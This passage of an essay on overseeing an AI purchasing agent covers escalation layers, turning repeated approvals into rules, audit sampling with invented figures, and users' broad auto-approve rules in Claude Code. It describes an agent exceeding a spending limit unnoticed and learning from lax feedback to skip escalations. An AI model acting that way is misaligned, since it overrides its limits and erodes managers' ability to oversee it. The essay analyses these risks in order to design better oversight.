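Suppose somebody uploads a faulty parts list, and the agent starts ordering 60 bearings that nobody needs. Each order passes the first three layers, because the parts are different, the supplier is familiar and the prices are low. The daily limit stops the agent after ten orders, so the company loses $10,000 instead of $60,000. As with small errors in a company's accounts, somebody has to consider the orders together as well as one at a time. If a workshop really is replacing all its bearings that day, the limit costs one $10 review.

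The cost of the whole policy can be estimated from invented weekly figures, with an attentive manager.

| Layer | Orders | Requests to the manager | Bad orders caught | Bad orders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 80 | 80 | 13 | 0 |
| Never ask | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge the rest | 620 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Daily limits | Included above | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 102 | 17 | 3 |

The 102 reviews cost $1,020 and the three missed orders cost $3,000. The agent's reasoning costs $310, because it judges only 620 orders. The manager's checks on 150 of the orders that went through cost $1,500, and renewing the standing list costs about $30 a week. The total is $5,860 a week, compared with $7,100 for the standard alone. If the four layers cost $8,000 to write and test, $6,000 more than the standard, the savings cover the difference in about five weeks.

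The detailed rule in the earlier comparison cost $3,800 a week, so although it cost $22,000 more to write, it would be cheaper overall than the four layers after about 11 weeks. That assumes it misses only three bad orders a week, and that suppliers and products don't change enough to make its limits obsolete. The four layers are also more useful for emergency repairs, because they need no separate table of limits and the agent can judge an unfamiliar job with the same test.

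The objection that judgment blurs violations still applies to the 620 orders that the agent judges. An auditor can check the other layers by searching the records. The manager should therefore use most of the 150 checks on those 620 orders and a few on orders covered by the standing list, in case that rule is wrong.

The standing list could well be wrong. If the $450 pump had been a regular monthly order, it would have been on the list, and the agent would have bought it for the closing workshop without considering whether anyone needed it. Nobody judges individual orders in the never-ask layer, so a mistake there repeats until someone notices. The manager can limit the damage by having the list expire every three months, much as OpenAI requires each scope to expire. If the list has 1,200 items and the manager reads 50 in ten minutes, renewing it takes four hours and costs $400 a quarter.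 Removing a workshop's items as soon as the company decides to close it would stop orders like the pump sooner.

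## Reviewing past decisions and turning repeated judgments into rules

The standing list in the purchasing policy records decisions the manager has already made. After approving the same monthly order of printer paper many times, the manager added it to the list so that the agent could stop asking. Courts turn standards into rules in much the same way, though often without planning to.

### How standards harden

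Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, imagines a theme park ride open to anyone "mature enough to ride". Suppose one attendant turns away a 12-year-old, another admits a similar 13-year-old, and a third decides that nobody who jumps the queue is mature enough. If those decisions bind later attendants, the park has something close to an age limit and a ban on queue-jumpers, although the sign hasn't changed.

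Kaplow describes precedent as converting a standard, perhaps only partly, into a rule, and asks why a lawmaker would wait for that to happen. Someone has to work out the rule eventually, and until then everyone does without its guidance. Waiting can bring in more information, but many courts know little more when they announce a precedent than they would have known at the start. Each case adds only one data point, so a lawmaker may learn more from a study.

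A company with a year of order records should study them now instead of waiting for questions to accumulate. For a new kind of purchase with no records, it can start with a standard and deliberately collect them. It can also choose which decisions to examine, whereas a court sees only the disputes that people bring.

People who apply standards also deliberately turn them into rules. Schauer (2005), in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards*, found that they import rules from elsewhere, limit their own freedom to decide, and fill gaps with three- and four-part tests. The title suggests they do this because making open choices repeatedly is a burden, which a rule removes.

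People are less keen on formal rules that bind them. In a 2005 lecture, *Rule-based decision-making in the development of legal institutions in political environments*, Schauer argued that decision-makers easily see the value of rules for their subordinates but overrate their own judgment. For example, recorded characteristics predict which past offenders will be dangerous better than trained clinicians' interviews do. A busy manager may therefore adopt private rules of thumb, such as approving anything from a familiar supplier, but resist writing them down where an auditor could check them.

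An agent that remembers past answers can also turn a standard into a rule. After the manager approves 20 filters, the agent might conclude that the manager never wants to be asked about filters. Coenen points out that a lower court can usually add detail to a higher court's standard without contradicting it, but has a harder time justifying a softer version of a higher court's rule. Adding detail to an escalation standard is riskier than adding it to a legal one, because a rule like "never ask about filters" removes questions that the manager hasn't agreed to drop.

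Higher courts sometimes forbid lower courts from turning a standard into a rule. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), Florida's highest court had required the government to produce a fixed set of training and performance records before it could rely on a drug-sniffing dog. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the checklist, partly because strong evidence on one point could make up for weak evidence on another. A company could similarly let the agent propose rules but require it to keep applying the standard until the manager adopts a rule. If the company banned proposals too, the manager would learn less from the agent's experiments, a drawback Coenen identifies for higher authorities and their subordinates.

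Some standards should stay open-ended. Waldron (2015), in *How to Do Things with Standards*, asks whether judges should treat a standard as an "inchoate" rule, to be made specific over time, or respect the fact that the lawmaker didn't write a rule. "Ask when the manager would object" can gradually become a list for common orders, but the clause about anything that would embarrass the company with a customer probably can't.

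### Learning from ordinary cases

Rules made from particular cases can fit other cases badly. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, Schauer argues that the case in front of a judge commands attention, so the judge may not notice how little it resembles the others that the new rule will cover. Schauer and Zeckhauser, in *The Trouble with Cases*, find the same distortion when regulators write rules in advance, because they often do so after a notorious and unusual event. Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts that the risk is real but thinks Schauer's overall verdict on the common law may be too severe.

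Suppose the purchasing company loses money on a fraudulent pump order, and the manager tells the agent to ask about every pump from then on. If the company buys 25 pumps a week and 0.5% of those orders are bad, the new rule costs $250 a week in reviews and prevents $125 of losses. The fraud was a good reason to look at pump orders, but the manager should have looked at several hundred, including ones where nothing went wrong, before writing the rule.

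### The audit

The agent should log every escalation, with the facts of the order, the clause that triggered it, the agent's estimate of the chance of an objection, the manager's answer, and how long the manager took to answer. The company also needs to review a random sample of the orders that the agent placed without asking, because the log doesn't include missed escalations. Under the four-layer policy, the agent makes about 1,326 requests a quarter and places 39 bad orders without asking, and even a perfect review of the requests would find none of those orders.

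A random number generator should pick the sample, since a person would tend to pick orders that look interesting. The company can sample some groups more heavily than others if it corrects for this when estimating the total number of bad orders. Suppose the manager's 150 weekly checks cover 130 of the 600 orders that the agent judged and let through, and 20 of the 300 on the standing list. Each bad order found on the standing list then represents 15 bad orders in that group, while each one found among the judged orders represents between four and five.

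The next step is to group the decisions by kind, using features that the agent or the payment system can detect before an order is placed. The reviewer should settle the groups before looking at the answers. Otherwise it is easy to define a group to fit a run of approvals.

A reviewer who has time and did not approve the original requests then judges each case again, without seeing the earlier answer or how the order turned out. Each case will get more attention if the reviewer sees 30 a day rather than 300 in an afternoon. Planting a few bad orders among the cases makes it possible to measure how many the reviewer catches.

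### How many clean reviews are enough

Suppose 300 careful reviews of one kind of order produce no refusals. If the true refusal rate were 1%, the chance of 300 approvals in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it would be smaller at any higher rate. The refusal rate is therefore probably below 1%. Under the rule of three, a shortcut from statistics, the highest plausible rate after *n* cases with no event is about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence.

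In the purchasing example, a review pays for itself only when more than 1% of orders are bad, so "do not ask" becomes defensible for that kind of order. For other prices:

clean reviews needed = 3 × (error cost ÷ review cost)

A $100 mistake needs 30 clean reviews, and a $20,000 mistake needs 6,000. With one refusal, the company needs about 475 reviews in total to support the same 1% limit, and with two it needs about 630. The reviewer shouldn't restart the count after each refusal, because enough restarts will produce a clean run by luck.

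A company that checks many kinds of order is also more likely to see one pass by luck. If ten kinds each had a true refusal rate of exactly 1%, the chance that at least one would pass the test would be about 40%. That mistake would cost little, because the company breaks even at 1%. A kind with a 2% refusal rate would pass only about once in 430 tries.

The calculation assumes that the 300 orders are separate decisions and that future orders will resemble them. If an assistant uploaded all 300 from ten parts lists, the company has closer to ten separate decisions than 300.

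Above all, the calculation assumes that somebody read the orders. A manager who presses "yes" every time would produce the same 300 approvals if half the orders were bad. A reviewer who reads only some of them is little better. If 2% of a kind of order were bad, a reviewer with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers would still approve all 300 orders 44% of the time. Their 300 approvals would show only that the bad rate is probably below about 7%. If a careful reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted bad orders, 300 clean reviews lower that limit to about 1.1%.

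### Writing, changing and retiring rules

The table shows part of an invented quarterly audit.

| Kind of order | Careful reviews | Objections | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloves, rags and other consumables reordered within 14 days | 310 | 0 | Adds an exception, so the agent stops asking |
| Machine parts reordered within 14 days | 150 | 45 | Keeps the rule |
| Usual supplier with new bank details | 40 | 0 | Keeps the rule |
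| Orders for a workshop that is closing | 24 | 15 | Writes a rule to always ask |
| First delivery to a new address (from the sample of orders placed without asking) | 60 | 4 | Writes a rule to always ask |

The exception for consumables saves $3,100 a quarter in reviews. In the worst plausible case, about 1% of these orders are bad and the company loses as much as it saves. It probably saves much more than it loses, since a second box of gloves gets used eventually. If the manager's original approvals were too hasty to rely on, reviewing all 310 again would cost $3,100, or one quarter's savings. A kind of order that comes up 30 times a year would take ten years to produce 300 cases, so it should stay under the standard.

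The bank details rule also has a clean record, but a payment to a criminal could cost $20,000. At 40 cases a quarter, the 6,000 clean reviews needed to drop the rule would take almost 40 years.

Adding a rule takes much less evidence than removing one. If the true objection rate were 1%, there would be a less than 2% chance of two or more objections in 20 reviews. The four objections to new addresses are stronger evidence, because even the lowest plausible objection rate is nearly 2%. The agent hadn't asked about any of those 60 orders, so only the random sample could reveal the problem.

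Once the agent stops asking about gloves, its decisions about them no longer appear in the escalation log, so the random sample has to keep covering them. If the sample turns up objections, the manager can restore the rule. Like the standing list, the exception should expire unless somebody renews it.

A better model can also make a rule unnecessary. OpenAI notes that some guidance in its Model Spec made up for weaknesses in earlier models, such as the advice to show their work before answering problems that needed calculation. Newer models learn to do this anyway. A purchasing company might have told an older agent to ask whenever an order mixed metric and imperial sizes. Before dropping that rule, the company should test the new agent on past mixed-unit orders.

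A policy may need revising for reasons other than an audit. OpenAI lists public feedback, ambiguities found in testing, changes in its wider policies, and new capabilities. Similarly, a purchasing policy would need a new clause before the agent was allowed to sign maintenance contracts, because past orders could not show what the manager thinks of such contracts.

Kaplow accepts that a rule is less valuable if it may change, but argues that the rule can still give useful guidance in the meantime. Revising a rule is probably easier with an agent that reads the current policy before every task, because it has no old habits to correct. An agent that has a memory or was trained on the old policy may keep following that policy, so the company should rerun its test cases after each change.

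### Rules that users write for themselves

People turn repeated approvals into rules even when nobody runs an audit. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Counting other shortcuts, 62% had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

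Most of the rules were very broad. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command run through an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly as broad. A user who has approved a few harmless Python scripts has evidence only about those scripts, but a rule that allows every Python command covers all the others too.

These rules were made without any of the audit's steps. The approvals behind them may have been reflexive, nobody sampled the commands that later ran without a prompt, and each rule covers a much wider group of cases than the user saw. However, the figures don't show how much harm the rules caused, and a user on a disposable machine may have little reason to want prompts.

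Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules and applies only the narrower ones before its reviewer model checks an action. The user's settings don't change, so the broad rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. An organisation can also add rules forbidding actions that the reviewer must never approve, even if a user asks for them.

A company could apply the same idea to its purchasing policy. Managers could write their own exceptions, but the payment system would accept only those that named a supplier, a type of part and an expiry date. It would accept "never ask about this supplier's filters before June" but reject "never ask about this supplier", which has no type of part or expiry date.

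### What an agent learns when nobody objects

A policy can also change in practice because nobody enforces it. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, model a state that sometimes chooses not to enforce its laws because enforcement is costly. When the state ignores clear violations of a rule, people get a relatively clear signal that it can't or won't act, and they can break the rule to some extent without punishment. When the state doesn't enforce a standard, the signal is noisier because the conduct may have been lawful, so people may keep complying even though the state lacks the capacity to enforce. Switching from rules to standards can therefore raise compliance in this model, whereas the usual view is that it lowers compliance because standards cost more to enforce.

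Suppose the purchasing agent places a $1,200 order without asking, despite the $1,000 limit, and nobody reacts. If it remembers past orders, it has clear evidence that the limit doesn't matter. If it instead places a doubtful $700 order without asking under the standard and nobody reacts, the manager may have agreed with the decision or may never have seen it.

The result comes from a model of people and states, so applying it to AI agents is an inference, and how far it applies depends on how the agent learns. An agent that starts each task with only the written policy learns nothing from past non-enforcement, whether the policy is a rule or a standard. An agent that remembers past orders is more like the people in the model, since it can notice that nobody enforced the limit.

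People in the model comply with an unenforced standard because they can't be sure that they will escape punishment. Training on feedback removes that doubt if it counts every order without a complaint as a success. It then rewards a missed escalation as much as a correct decision not to ask, and it may penalise needless escalations because managers complain about them. The agent would learn to ask less under either a rule or a standard, and a standard may do worse because its violations are harder to find afterwards.

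The company should therefore record orders that nobody checked as "not reviewed" instead of "approved", and leave them out of the agent's feedback. The agent can learn from the audited sample instead, including orders where it should have asked. If the payment system enforces a limit, the agent has no chance to learn that the limit can be broken.
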